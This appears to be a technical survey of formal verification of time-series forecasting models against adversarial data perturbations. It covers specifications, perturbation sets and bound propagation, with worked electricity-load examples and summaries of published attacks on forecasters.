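# Formal verification of forecasting models against adversarial data perturbations

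## What does it mean to prove that a forecast is robust?

Formal robustness verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that no small change in a model's input data can push its output past a stated limit. A forecasting model's output is a number, or a series of numbers, computed from past data, such as tomorrow's electricity load, the charge left in a battery, or the working life left in an engine. The sensor logs and sales records behind such forecasts contain errors, and someone could falsify them, so the people who rely on a forecast have reason to ask how much a bad reading can change it. Unlike a test, which covers only the bad readings someone tried, a proof covers every bad reading in a set that someone must first define.

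A forecaster takes a window of past observations and predicts values over a horizon of future steps. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, also allow outside inputs. A retailer's model, for example, might use past sales, prices, and past and planned promotions. A classifier can take the same kind of data, but it returns one label from a fixed list. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, worked on a program that takes the spin rate and friction of a satellite's reaction wheel, the disc that turns the craft, and labels the wheel as healthy or as having one of four faults. A forecaster might use the same readings to predict next month's friction.

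An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, within some limit, that does as much damage to the output as possible. The mathematics is the same whether the change comes from an attacker or from a drifting sensor whose worst-case effect an engineer wants to know. "Robust" is a less precise term. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* that research on the subject has produced numerous definitions, some only implicit, so a claim that a model "is robust" means little until the definition is stated.

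### The specification

A claim that a verifier can prove has two parts, a perturbation set P(x) around the original input x and a condition on the output. Together they form a specification:

for every x' in P(x), the output f(x') meets the condition.

Most verification software works with claims of this form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest in which research teams run their verifiers on shared problems. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its input, a condition on its output and a time limit.

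For a classifier, the usual condition is that the label stays the same:

for every x' in P(x), label(x') = label(x).

For a forecaster, the usual condition is that the forecast moves by no more than a tolerance ε:

for every x' in P(x), |f(x') − f(x)| ≤ ε.

*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) uses nearly this form for models that predict from time series. If every input value changes by less than δ, every output value must change by less than ε. Aviation engineers call the same property stability. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) writes it with a lower and an upper limit for each output, and defines a quantity equal to the largest amount by which any output goes above its upper limit or below its lower one. The property holds if the maximum of that quantity over the whole perturbation set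 is zero or less. This makes verification a maximisation problem, and most of the algorithms treat it as one.

The two conditions are similar, but only the forecast's includes a tolerance, ε. A classifier's scores can shift considerably before its label changes, whereas almost any change in the input window changes a forecast a little. Nearly every useful forecasting model would therefore fail a condition that allowed no change in its output. Someone has to choose ε, and the value of the proof depends on that choice.

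### A proof by hand

A small example shows the whole procedure. Suppose a utility predicts the next hour's load, in megawatts, from the last three hourly readings:

forecast = 1.5x(t) − 0.7x(t−1) + 0.2x(t−2).

Each meter reading may be off by up to 2 MW in either direction, independently of the others. The perturbation set is then a box: three intervals, each 4 MW wide, around the three readings. (Other sets, which suit other kinds of bad data, come in the next section.)

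Write a, b and c for the errors in x(t), x(t−1) and x(t−2). The forecast moves by 1.5a − 0.7b + 0.2c. Each term is largest when its error sits at the end of its interval with the sign that matches the coefficient, so the movement can never exceed

2 × (1.5 + 0.7 + 0.2) = 4.8 MW.

The errors +2, −2 and +2 reach that figure exactly. The results for readings of 100, 104 and 110 MW, oldest first, are as follows.

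| Errors, oldest reading first (MW) | Forecast (MW) | Movement (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 112.2 | 0 |
| +2, +2, +2 | 114.2 | 2.0 |
| 0, 0, +2 | 115.2 | 3.0 |
| +2, −2, +2 | 117.0 | 4.8 |

A meter that reads 2 MW too high every hour shifts the forecast by only 2 MW, because the coefficients add up to one. The worst-case error alternates in sign, because the model treats the resulting zigzag as the start of a steep rise. Considering only a miscalibrated meter would therefore underestimate the worst case by more than half.

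With a tolerance of 5 MW, the calculation proves the property, because the bound of 4.8 MW is below the tolerance and holds at every point of the box, including those nobody tests. With a tolerance of 4 MW, the property is false. The alternating error is a counterexample, an allowed perturbation that breaks the specification, and anyone can check it with a calculator.

### Proved, refuted or unknown

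A verifier can also fail to reach an answer. Suppose an analyst bounds the same forecaster by giving all three readings the largest coefficient, 1.5. The result, 2 × 4.5 = 9 MW, is a correct but loose upper limit. It proves that the forecast is robust for a tolerance of 10 MW. For a tolerance of 5 MW the result is "unknown", because a bound of 9 MW is too large to prove robustness but doesn't show that an allowed error can move the forecast that far.

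The analyst's method is sound, meaning it never declares a false property proved, but it is not complete. A complete verifier, given enough time, always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Completeness is attainable on small networks. Longuet and colleagues used a verifier called Marabou, which can return a guarantee, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. It always reached a conclusion on their two networks, each of which had a single hidden layer of ten ReLU units (units that pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero).

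The same distinction applies to models with numerical outputs, for which the verifier computes a set of outputs. Pal and colleagues call such a set sound if it contains every output the model can produce from the perturbation set, and complete if it also contains nothing else. Their own sets are sound but larger than the true set of outputs. They count a time step as robust when the computed range lies inside the permitted band and as non-robust otherwise. However, a range may extend outside the band because the model can actually fail or only because the bound is loose, so a "non-robust" result without a counterexample means only that robustness was not proved.

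The competition's scoring treats the verdicts similarly. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Nobody knows the right answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a counterexample that works. Ladner and colleagues tightened that check in 2026. Earlier contests had allowed small numerical errors, which can make two opposite answers to the same problem both count as right. For example, the load forecaster stays within a tolerance of exactly 4.8 MW when a reading can be off by at most 2 MW. If the organisers accept a reading that is off by 2.01 MW, the forecast can move by 4.824 MW, and one tool could prove the property while another "refuted" it. Under the new rule, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. A counterexample whose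 output meets the condition for a violation only within a margin of 0.0001 still earns its points, but it can no longer overturn another tool's proof.

Searching for counterexamples takes much less computation than proving that none exist, but a long search that finds none is not a proof. The load forecaster illustrates this too. If a tester draws the three errors uniformly at random from the box, the forecast moves by more than 4 MW in only about 1.3% of draws. Fifty draws will, more often than not, reveal no violation of the 4 MW tolerance, even though the forecaster can exceed it. The forecaster can also exceed a tolerance of 4.5 MW, but only about one draw in 1,500 shows this.

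Attacks that follow the slope of the model do far better than random draws, and on a linear model they find the worst case in one step. In a neural network the slope varies with the input, so an attack can stop at a local maximum that isn't the worst case. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier used at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory. It helps operators align crystals that steer stray particles out of the beam. The researchers describe the best attacks of this type as sound but incomplete. Applied to an attack rather than a proof, "sound" means that any counterexample it finds is genuine. "Incomplete" means that a failed attack doesn't rule out a counterexample, because the attack follows the slope instead of checking every allowed value.

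One entrant in the 2026 competition, SobolBox, did report properties as proved when its search found no violation. It samples the perturbation set, improves the most promising samples, and checks whether the range of outputs it has seen stays within the limits. Its own description calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", because sampling can miss extreme outputs and give a range that is too narrow. A proof needs a range that is certain to contain every possible output. Bounding methods provide this because their range is either exact or too wide.

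### One window or every window

Most proofs about neural networks are local, meaning they hold around one given input. A certificate for Tuesday's noon window covers the allowed errors in that window, and the one o'clock window needs its own certificate. A global property must hold for every input.

This difference doesn't show up in the load forecaster. The calculation didn't use the readings 100, 104 and 110, so the 4.8 MW bound holds for any three readings. Proving the global result takes no extra work for linear models. But a network of ReLU units behaves like one linear model in one region of its inputs and like a different one in the next, so a proof for the first region doesn't cover the second.

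*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains how global properties differ from local ones. In a local property, the clean output is a known number, and the verifier considers one run of the network at a time. A global property compares runs, requiring that any two inputs that are close together give outputs that agree. The naive version of this is too strict for classifiers, since any classifier that uses two labels must switch between them somewhere, and two inputs on either side of the switch violate the property however close they are. A forecaster has no such switch, so a good model could satisfy a requirement like "no two windows within 2 MW of each other give forecasts more than 5 MW apart".

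"Global" also has a weaker sense. Pal and colleagues report "global robustness" as the percentage of 100 consecutive time steps at which the local property held. This percentage is a useful summary of the 100 results, but it doesn't prove that the property holds at any other step.

### What the tolerance has to settle

The tolerance should depend on how the forecast is used. If the utility keeps 5 MW of generation in reserve against forecast error, a proof at 5 MW is useful to its operators, but an equally valid proof at 50 MW is not. The unit also matters, because a percentage tolerance is strictest when the values are smallest, which may not be when strictness is needed. For example, a tolerance of 5% allows 5 MW when the load is 100 MW but only 1 MW when it is 20 MW.

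A less obvious choice is where to center the permitted band. The formula above centers it on the clean forecast, f(x). Pal and colleagues state that formula, but their battery and engine tests check a different property, because they center the band on the actual value, allowing plus or minus 5% around the true charge and plus or minus 10 around the true remaining life. Suppose the clean forecast is 112.2 MW, the actual load turns out to be 115 MW, and the forecast ranges from 107.4 to 117.0 MW under the allowed errors. A band of 5 MW around the clean forecast runs from 107.2 to 117.2 MW and contains that range. A band of 5 MW around the actual load runs from 110 to 120 MW and does not. The model is equally sensitive in both cases, but the second test also counts the 2.8 MW by which the clean forecast was already wrong.

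A model that ignores its input and always predicts the same number passes every test centred on its own forecast. If the test is centred on the true value instead, an inaccurate model fails before anyone alters the data. A band around the true value is still useful because users care about the final error, but they cannot tell from a failure whether to look for a more accurate model or a steadier one. This test also needs the true value, which for a real forecast is known only after the event. Yoon and colleagues treat robustness and accuracy as separate questions. A forecaster that is robust around its own forecast and accurate on clean data will stay accurate on altered data, because its error there is at most the clean error plus the tolerance. Here that gives 2.8 + 5 = 7.8 MW.

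The specification must also state which future steps it covers. Yoon and colleagues require the limit to hold at each step of the horizon separately. The load forecaster meets the 5 MW tolerance for the next hour but not for the two hours after it, so it fails a specification for the whole horizon. To predict two hours ahead, it takes its first forecast as if it were a reading. The errors a, b and c then move the second forecast by 1.55a − 0.85b + 0.3c, at most 5.4 MW. The third forecast moves by at most 5.14 MW and the fourth by at most 4.89 MW.

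Limits on single steps can also miss what the user cares about. A grid operator may worry less about the level of the load than about its rise from one hour to the next, which determines how fast power stations must respond. The separate limits of 4.8 and 5.4 MW show only that the predicted rise shifts by at most 10.2 MW. Subtracting the two formulas first cancels most of the error and shows that the rise shifts by 0.05a − 0.15b + 0.1c, which is never more than 0.6 MW, so the model is very steady on this measure even though it looked fragile hour by hour.

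### Conditions other than a tolerance

A monotonicity property restricts the direction in which a forecast may move, rather than how far. For example, if a sign of wear in an engine gets worse, the estimate of its remaining life must not go up. Local versions compare the outputs for altered inputs with one known output, as in Pal and colleagues' definition, while global versions compare pairs of runs. The load forecaster fails the plausible requirement that higher past load never lowers the forecast, because an extra megawatt in x(t−1) alone lowers it by 0.7 MW.

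An if-then range requires the output to stay within set limits whenever the inputs lie within set ranges, which are not centred on any particular window. For example, a rule might require the load forecast to stay between 50 and 150 MW whenever the last three readings are all between 80 and 120 MW. The forecast lies between 52 and 148 MW for every such window, so the rule holds.

The best-known example of verifying these properties in forecasting comes from aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace ran a joint project on formal methods in the assurance of machine-learning systems. Cofer (2023) reports that the project verified the stability, robustness and monotonicity of its example, an estimator of remaining useful life. The estimator also became a benchmark in the verification competition, and in 2026 the benchmark comprised three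 networks and 62 problems, with if-then ranges among the properties. The competition's original specification language could not express global monotonicity, because it could not describe two runs of the same network in one property. The second version of the language, new in 2026, can do this, and Ladner and colleagues list a monotonicity benchmark, built on networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, that exists only in that version.

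Many forecasters predict a probability distribution instead of a single number, often as a set of quantiles. The 90th percentile, for instance, is the value that the load should stay below nine times in ten. If the model outputs quantiles directly, each is an ordinary number, so a specification can limit how far it moves or require that the 90th percentile never fall below the 50th. Yoon and colleagues compare whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A small average can hide a large change in one part of the distribution. If a perturbation raises the top 5% of a load forecast by 20 MW and leaves the rest unchanged, the Wasserstein distance is only 1 MW, but the 97th percentile rises by 20 MW. Anyone who plans reserves from the high quantiles therefore needs a limit on those quantiles.

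### Runs of overlapping windows

A deployed model forecasts repeatedly, moving its input window forward one step each time, so a single false reading remains an input to every forecast until it leaves the window. In the load forecaster, a reading that is 2 MW too high raises the forecast by 3 MW when it is the latest reading, lowers the next hour's forecast by 1.4 MW, raises the one after that by 0.4 MW, and then has no further effect.

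Requirements on such a run need a language that can express conditions over time, such as signal temporal logic. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) defines the logic's two main operators. "Always" means that a condition holds at every point of an interval, and "eventually" means that it holds at one or more points. With these, an engineer can tolerate a brief disturbance but forbid a lasting one. For the load forecaster, the alternating error proved that errors can raise the forecast by more than 4 MW, but they never do so in two consecutive hours. To raise the second forecast that much, the reading that is x(t) in the first window and x(t−1) in the second must be too low, and a low reading there rules out a rise that large in the first forecast. A verifier that treated the two windows separately could not prove this, because it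 could choose a high value for the shared reading in one window and a low value in the other.

Fink and colleagues require this consistency in their study of the CERN classifier. They look for adversarial sequences, which are runs of consecutive windows that the model mislabels under perturbations that agree wherever the windows overlap, and they dismiss a run of length one as spurious. Their attack found errors that persisted across neighbouring windows. They did not attempt a proof, partly because the classifier rescales each window by its own mean and spread, which verifiers need special methods to bound. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and Joost-Pieter Katoen turn to proof in a 2026 extended abstract, *Verifying STL Properties of Sliding-Window Neural Classifiers under Adversarial Perturbations*, which uses signal temporal logic to state what a classifier must do over a run of windows. It was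 accepted at a workshop on formal requirements engineering and AI, according to RWTH Aachen's *Paper at RExAI 2026*. The abstract still deals with labels. A proof for a forecaster would need to treat readings shared between windows in the same way, and to set a tolerance at every step.

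## Which changes to the input data are the proofs about?

A robustness proof covers only the changes in its perturbation set, so two proofs with the same tolerance can guarantee very different things. The changes considered here are to the data that a trained forecasting model receives when it makes a forecast. Altering the training data is called poisoning and requires a different kind of proof.

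### Boxes, balls and single readings

The forecaster receives the window x' = x + δ, where δ is the list of errors. Most perturbation sets limit the size of δ, but they differ in how size is measured.

The box used for the load forecaster lets each reading i change by any δᵢ with |δᵢ| ≤ r. Researchers call it an l∞ ("l-infinity") ball. It suits a meter whose maker guarantees each reading to within r, but it excludes any case where even one reading is off by more than r.

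A Euclidean, or l2, ball limits the errors jointly by requiring that √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) ≤ r. It suits many small, independent random errors, whose combined size is fairly predictable. In a long window, it excludes even slight errors that all the readings share. With r = 2 MW, one reading can be off by 2 MW if the others are exact, but an error shared by all 96 hourly readings in a four-day window can be at most about 0.2 MW.

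A sparse, or l0, set allows at most k readings to be altered (δᵢ ≠ 0). A garbled transmission or a hijacked meter can cause such errors. The set excludes cases where every reading is slightly wrong, as happens with all real meters. It also doesn't limit the size of each error, so it usually needs a second limit that does. If the load forecaster's latest reading drops from 110 MW to zero because the meter has failed, the forecast falls by 165 MW.

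Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, connect the choice of limit to the checks an attacker must get past. One detector may react to the number of changed entries, another to the average change and another to the largest change.

For the load forecaster, whose coefficients are 1.5, −0.7 and 0.2, sets of size 2 MW give these worst cases:

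| Perturbation set | Worst errors, oldest reading first (MW) | Movement (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Box, r = 2 | +2, −2, +2 | 4.8 |
| Euclidean ball, r = 2 | +0.24, −0.84, +1.80 | 3.33 |
| One altered reading, off by at most 2 | 0, 0, +2 | 3.0 |

The dual-norm rule produces these numbers. For a linear forecaster with coefficients w, the largest movement over all errors with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ r is

r × ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

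For the box, p is infinite and q is 1, so the rule gives the sum of the absolute coefficients, as in the calculation by hand. For the Euclidean ball, p and q are both 2, and the rule gives √(1.5² + 0.7² + 0.2²), or about 1.67. If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute errors (p = 1), then q is infinite and only the largest coefficient, 1.5, counts, because the attacker moves the forecast most by putting all the error into one reading. A count of altered readings isn't a norm, but the calculation is just as easy, since it only requires adding the k largest absolute coefficients. Two altered readings can move the forecast by up to 2 × (1.5 + 0.7) = 4.4 MW.

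The Euclidean ball contains every error of up to 2 MW in a single input, and the box contains the ball, so the box's bound of 4.8 MW is valid for all three sets. A ball that contains the box needs a radius of 2√3 MW, or about 3.46 MW, and gives a looser bound of 5.8 MW.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) gives the Euclidean rule for a linear forecaster with several output steps. The largest change in the whole forecast, measured as a Euclidean length, is r times the largest singular value of H, the matrix of coefficients with one row for each future step. For the load forecaster's first two hours and r = 2 MW, this is 4.89 MW. The separate limits for the two hours, 3.33 and 3.59 MW, would combine to 4.90 MW if the same errors changed both hours' forecasts the most. The two totals are almost equal, so the worst errors for each hour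 are nearly the same.

### Which features, and at which time steps?

Many forecasting models take several features as input at every time step. Pal and colleagues classify noise by how many features and time steps it affects. In each case, an affected value can vary within an interval around its true value, and every other value stays fixed.

| Noise | Altered values | Battery model (5 features, 30 steps) | Engine model (17 features, 30 steps) |
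|---|---|---|---|
| SFSI: single feature, single instance | x[f, t] for one f and one t | 1 | 1 |
| SFAI: single feature, all instances | x[f, t] for one f and every t | 30 | 30 |
| MFSI: multiple features, single instance | x[f, t] for every f and one t | 5 | 17 |
| MFAI: multiple features, all instances | x[f, t] for every f and every t | 150 | 510 |

A glitch in one sensor is an SFSI fault, and constant vibration in one sensor is an SFAI fault. A brief failure of the logger that records all the sensors is an MFSI fault. Pal and colleagues put their single-instance noise on the last step of the window, so their proof doesn't cover the same glitch one step earlier. A sparse set with k = 1 would cover a glitch in one sensor at any step.

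The paper leaves out MFAI noise (noise in all features at every time step) for the engine model because the computation was too heavy, and adds that noise in all features over a long period is unlikely in industry. This is reasonable for large faults, but every sensor has limited accuracy, so small errors in all features at every step are normal.

Outside inputs are often easier to falsify than a company's own records. For example, a utility measures its own load but may fetch temperature forecasts from an internet service. The perturbation set for this case lets each temperature Tᵢ change to any T'ᵢ with |T'ᵢ − Tᵢ| ≤ r and keeps the load readings and the calendar fixed. The temperatures can vary independently, although real forecast errors tend to be similar in neighbouring cities.

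Chen, Tan and Zhang used this set in 2019 to attack three neural networks that forecast Swiss electricity load, normally between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. The attacker could not see the networks' parameters, so it either trained a substitute network and attacked that, or queried the real network to estimate how its forecasts changed with the inputs. Shifting temperatures by at most 4°F (2.2°C) raised the average error from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%. A shift of only 1°F moved one network's forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours. In a simulated power system with seven generators, the 4°F attacks left too little generation running, and the operator had to cut off some demand on 19 or 22 of 70 days, depending on the version of the attack.

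*Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, a follow-up by Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019), added transmission lines. On a standard test network with 14 connection points, an attacker who knew the layout and could shift temperature data by 5°F forced cuts on more than 100 of 122 test days, compared with none under clean forecasts.

The "clean" temperatures in these experiments were real day-ahead weather forecasts, including their ordinary errors. The networks worked despite those errors but failed on deliberately chosen errors of a few degrees, so a test on past weather forecasts would not have exposed the weakness.

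### Changes in timing and shape

Clock drift and delayed records change when a value appears without changing the value itself. Dynamic time warping accounts for such changes by stretching and compressing two series in time until they match as well as possible. DTW(x, x') is the total difference that remains between matched readings, and the perturbation set contains every x' with DTW(x, x') ≤ r. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) argues from theory and experiments that this distance suits time series better than Euclidean distance.

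Warping distance may suit forecasting models less well, because they depend on timing. Suppose the true readings are 100, 100 and 110 MW and a clock fault turns them into 100, 110 and 110. Warping matches the two series perfectly, so their distance is zero and even a set with r = 0 contains this error, which lowers the load forecast from 115 to 108 MW. A small r also excludes a slight constant offset on a flat series, because warping cannot reduce the difference.

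Another approach constrains summary statistics. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, present a method called TSA-STAT, in which an altered series has to keep its statistical features close to those of the original:

|Sⱼ(x') − Sⱼ(x)| ≤ rⱼ for each statistic Sⱼ.

The attack applies a polynomial to the series instead of only adding errors to it, so it can produce altered series that additive attacks miss. A drifting amplifier could cause this kind of change. The method also includes a certificate that extends an earlier technique based on random noise.

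TSA-STAT deals with classifiers, and its statistics can miss changes that affect a forecast. Reversing the readings 100, 104 and 110 preserves their mean, spread and every other statistic that ignores order, but lowers the load forecast from 112.2 to 99.2 MW. A set of allowed inputs for forecasters would need to be defined with statistics that depend on order, such as the average change from one hour to the next.

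### Scale, smoothness, overlap and normalization

A single radius for all inputs makes little sense when some are in megawatts and others in degrees. A box can have a separate limit rᵢ for each input, and the output of a linear forecaster with weights wᵢ can then change by at most the sum of |wᵢ|rᵢ. If the load forecaster also added 3 MW for each degree of temperature, an allowed error of 2 degrees would add 6 MW to the bound.

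Researchers often set these limits by formula, and the choice of formula can greatly affect how much error is allowed. Pal and colleagues use a percentage of each feature's mean, which would allow almost no noise in a battery current that averages close to zero because it swings between charging and discharging. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a chosen setting by the variance of the window. Variance is in squared units, so the limit depends on the unit of measurement unless the data is standardized first. For a window with a standard deviation of 10 MW, a setting of 0.25 allows errors of 25 MW if the data is in megawatts, but only 0.025 MW if the same data is in gigawatts.

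Neighbouring values in a series are usually similar, and many faults also change slowly. The box does not account for this. Its worst case for the load forecaster is a zigzag, which a drifting meter would not produce. If errors can still reach 2 MW but neighbouring errors can differ by at most 1 MW, the worst case drops from 4.8 to 2.7 MW. Such conditions are linear inequalities. The sets Pal and colleagues compute with can represent them, although their tests used plain intervals.

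When windows overlap, a shared reading must have the same error in every window that contains it, a condition Fink and colleagues also imposed on their classifier attacks. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that earlier attacks on forecasters optimized each window separately and so gave the same reading contradictory values. Nobody could carry out such an attack on a real record. The paper's method assigns one error to each time stamp.

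Requiring each reading to have the same error in every window greatly reduces the limit on accumulated error. If each window of the load forecaster could have its own worst errors, the forecasts for 24 consecutive hours could exceed the clean ones by 24 × 4.8 = 115.2 MWh in total. With one error per reading, most of the effects cancel and the limit is 50 MWh. A proof for separate windows also holds for the whole run, because it covers every combination of errors the run allows. An attack on separate windows may be impossible in the run, since it may give the same reading different errors in different windows.

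Finally, when inputs are normalized, an error in one reading can change every value in the window. Many forecasting models first subtract the window's mean and divide by its standard deviation. The readings 100, 104 and 110 become −1.14, −0.16 and 1.30. If a spike raises the last reading to 150, they become −0.79, −0.62 and 1.41. The normalized values of the two older readings change even though the readings themselves do not. If a verifier applies its perturbation set after normalization and lets only one value vary, its proof covers a different fault from a spike in one raw reading.

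In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested reversible instance normalization, a common version of this step, under simulated sensor faults. On all four datasets, the worst fault increased the error by a larger factor with the normalization than without it, on average over four model designs, and the result held for three random seeds. On two of the datasets, the normalization also made forecasts from clean data more accurate.

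### What attacks and fault tests have found

Zhang and colleagues attacked six time-series foundation models, large forecasters that learn from data in many fields and can forecast new series without further training. The perturbation set allowed changes to at most a share r of the readings, each by no more than the scaled limit described above. The models read 128 past values from each of eight datasets, and the results are averages over limits from 0.25 to 1 and shares from a quarter to all of the readings.

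When the attacker could use the model's gradients, the error of Google's TimesFM rose by 15 to 49 times its clean value, depending on the dataset. For the other three models that could be attacked this way, the error rose by 4% to 163%. The paper says "even minimal perturbations" can change forecasts significantly, but these figures are averages that include large perturbations, where the attacker could change every reading by the full variance of the window.

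The results for TimeMoE, one of those three models, also show why withstanding a weak attack is poor evidence of robustness. On all eight datasets, a random search that used only the model's outputs did more damage than the slope-following attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's internal switching between sub-networks disrupts the slope.

The forecast was most sensitive to changes in the most recent readings, as in the load forecaster. With half of the readings open to attack, lengthening the window from 128 to 512 past values raised the error more than sevenfold. But the longer window also enlarged the perturbation set, because 256 readings could be attacked instead of 64.

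Anand and Pappas don't use fixed limits. They think real attackers worry about detection rather than the size of δ, so the set they consider contains every attack that doesn't set off an alarm. They tested Spacetime, a forecaster built from state-space models, which update a hidden state at each step by linear equations, with two detectors. One was a small neural network that checks whether the data look normal, and the other measured the size of the forecast error. The mean absolute errors, in each dataset's own units, were as follows:

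| Dataset | Clean | Gradient attack, network detector | Gradient attack, error detector | Model-free attack, error detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.01206 | 0.06922 | 0.0692 | 0.2607 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 8.89 | 12.43 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 379.5 | 922.4 |

Under the gradient attack, the error on traffic rose almost sixfold and the error on births by 0.3%. The small rise on births doesn't show that the model is robust, because the model-free attack more than doubled its error. That attack multiplies the whole window by one factor, chosen to keep the forecast error just below the alarm level. It needs no access to the forecaster, but it does need a good estimate of the future values. The gradient attack moves in steps of fixed length, which Anand and Pappas describe as small in this comparison, so on births it probably stopped well short of what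 the detector would have allowed. The river-flow error of 8.89 is lower than the clean error, which suggests that the columns don't all use the same test windows, so small differences between them call for caution.

Windmann and colleagues simulated faults instead of attacks. They drew the severity at random for each of eight faults, including drift of up to 0.75 standard deviations, spikes of up to 7.5 standard deviations, frozen sensors, stretched time and gaps of up to half the window. The most damaging fault depended on the task. It was mostly noise for two datasets where the model predicted a single quantity, either air pollution or a turbine's power. Frozen or missing data usually did more harm for two datasets where the model predicted every input series. One of these two records an electricity transformer. When the models predicted only its oil temperature over the same 96 hours,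 errors in the recorded values became the most damaging kind of fault for all seven forecasters. A perturbation set that suits one forecaster may therefore omit the most damaging fault for another, even when both use the same sensors.

### Does an unrealistic set spoil the proof?

Belkhouja and Doppa object that norm balls don't capture what makes two time series similar. In their experiments, an altered series could be further from the original than two series from different classes were from each other. A classifier may therefore be right to give such a series a different label.

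A proof covers realistic changes to the input data as long as the set it checks contains them, even if that set also contains unrealistic ones. If no change within a given range can move a forecast by more than 5 MW, then meter drift and rounding errors within that range can't either. But a counterexample found by a verifier may be a zigzag that no meter would produce, in which case it doesn't show whether real faults are dangerous.

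A set that contains the realistic changes can also be very large. Suppose the load data arrive an hour late, so that the forecaster reads 98, 100 and 104 MW instead of 100, 104 and 110. This delay lowers the forecast by 6.6 MW. The smallest box that contains the change has r = 6, and its bound is 14.4 MW. A better verifier cannot reduce that bound, because it is the exact worst case for the box.

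The box also contains windows that could be accurate records of another day. If the load really had been 98, 100 and 104 MW, a forecast of about 105.6 MW might be correct. An accurate model would then have to give that forecast, so it could not meet a tolerance much below 6.6 MW. This is the forecasting version of Belkhouja and Doppa's objection, and it applies to any perturbation set that includes the delay.

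A smaller, more exact set of changes is sometimes easy to check. If one sensor freezes at some point in a window of 96 readings and stays frozen, there are 95 possible altered windows, and an engineer can run the forecaster on all of them without a verifier. If several sensors freeze at different times, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test this way.

Some changes don't fit in any bounded set. Gaussian noise can take any value, so a box contains it only with some probability. A box of three standard deviations contains 99.7% of single readings, but all 96 readings of a window stay inside it only 77% of the time. Anand and Pappas describe a harder case, in which an attack on certain linear forecasters makes the hidden state grow without limit while the detector registers almost nothing. Since the attack has no maximum size, no ball contains it. An engineer who wants a proof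 would first have to restrict the input, for example by rejecting readings outside the meter's physical range.

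## How does a verifier bound every possible forecast at once?

For the linear load forecaster, one formula gave the worst case exactly. A neural network has no such formula, because each ReLU unit follows one linear rule when its input is positive and another when it is negative. Verifiers instead use bound propagation. They start from limits on the inputs and compute, layer by layer, limits that contain every value a neuron can take. The limits on the last layer then contain every possible forecast.

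A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to compare the methods:

y = relu(x1 + x2) − relu(x1 − x2), where relu(z) = max(z, 0).

The clean input is (1, 1), so the clean forecast is 2, and each input can be off by up to 0.5. The forecast equals 2·x2 when x1 is at least x2, and x1 + x2 otherwise, so it lies between 1 and 3. This is within the tolerance of 1.2, which allows forecasts from 0.8 to 3.2. The range is easy to find by hand here, but it is difficult to get a general method to prove that the forecast stays within tolerance.

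### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method gives each neuron a lowest and a highest value. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix W and adds b then gives

μ' = Wμ + b and r' = |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [relu(l), relu(u)]. In the two-input network, x1 + x2 has centre 2 and radius 1, and x1 − x2 has centre 0 and radius 1:

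| | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | [1, 3] | [−1, 1] |
| After the ReLU | [1, 3] | [0, 1] |

The forecast is the difference between the two, so it lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 3 − 0 = 3. The lower limit is below 0.8, so the verdict is "unknown".

This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The method works the same way for a convolutional layer, which slides one short filter of weights along the series. The verifier applies the filter to the centres, and a copy of the filter with the absolute values of its weights to the radii.

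Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for a single linear layer, where the radius formula is the sum of absolute coefficients that gave 4.8 MW for the load forecaster. The bounds can become loose when one layer feeds another. In the two-input network, a forecast of 0 would need relu(x1 + x2) to be 1, which requires x1 to be 0.5, and relu(x1 − x2) to be 1, which requires x1 to be 1.5. No input can meet both conditions, but interval arithmetic still combines the two extremes because, as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains, it doesn't track dependencies among the hidden neurons.

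*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) calls this the dependency problem and illustrates it with a small network that outputs a steering angle. Its two hidden units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. For x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5, intervals give an angle between 0 and 22. Both units stay positive, so the output is x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16. Intervals therefore cannot prove that the angle stays within a safety limit of 20, even though it does.

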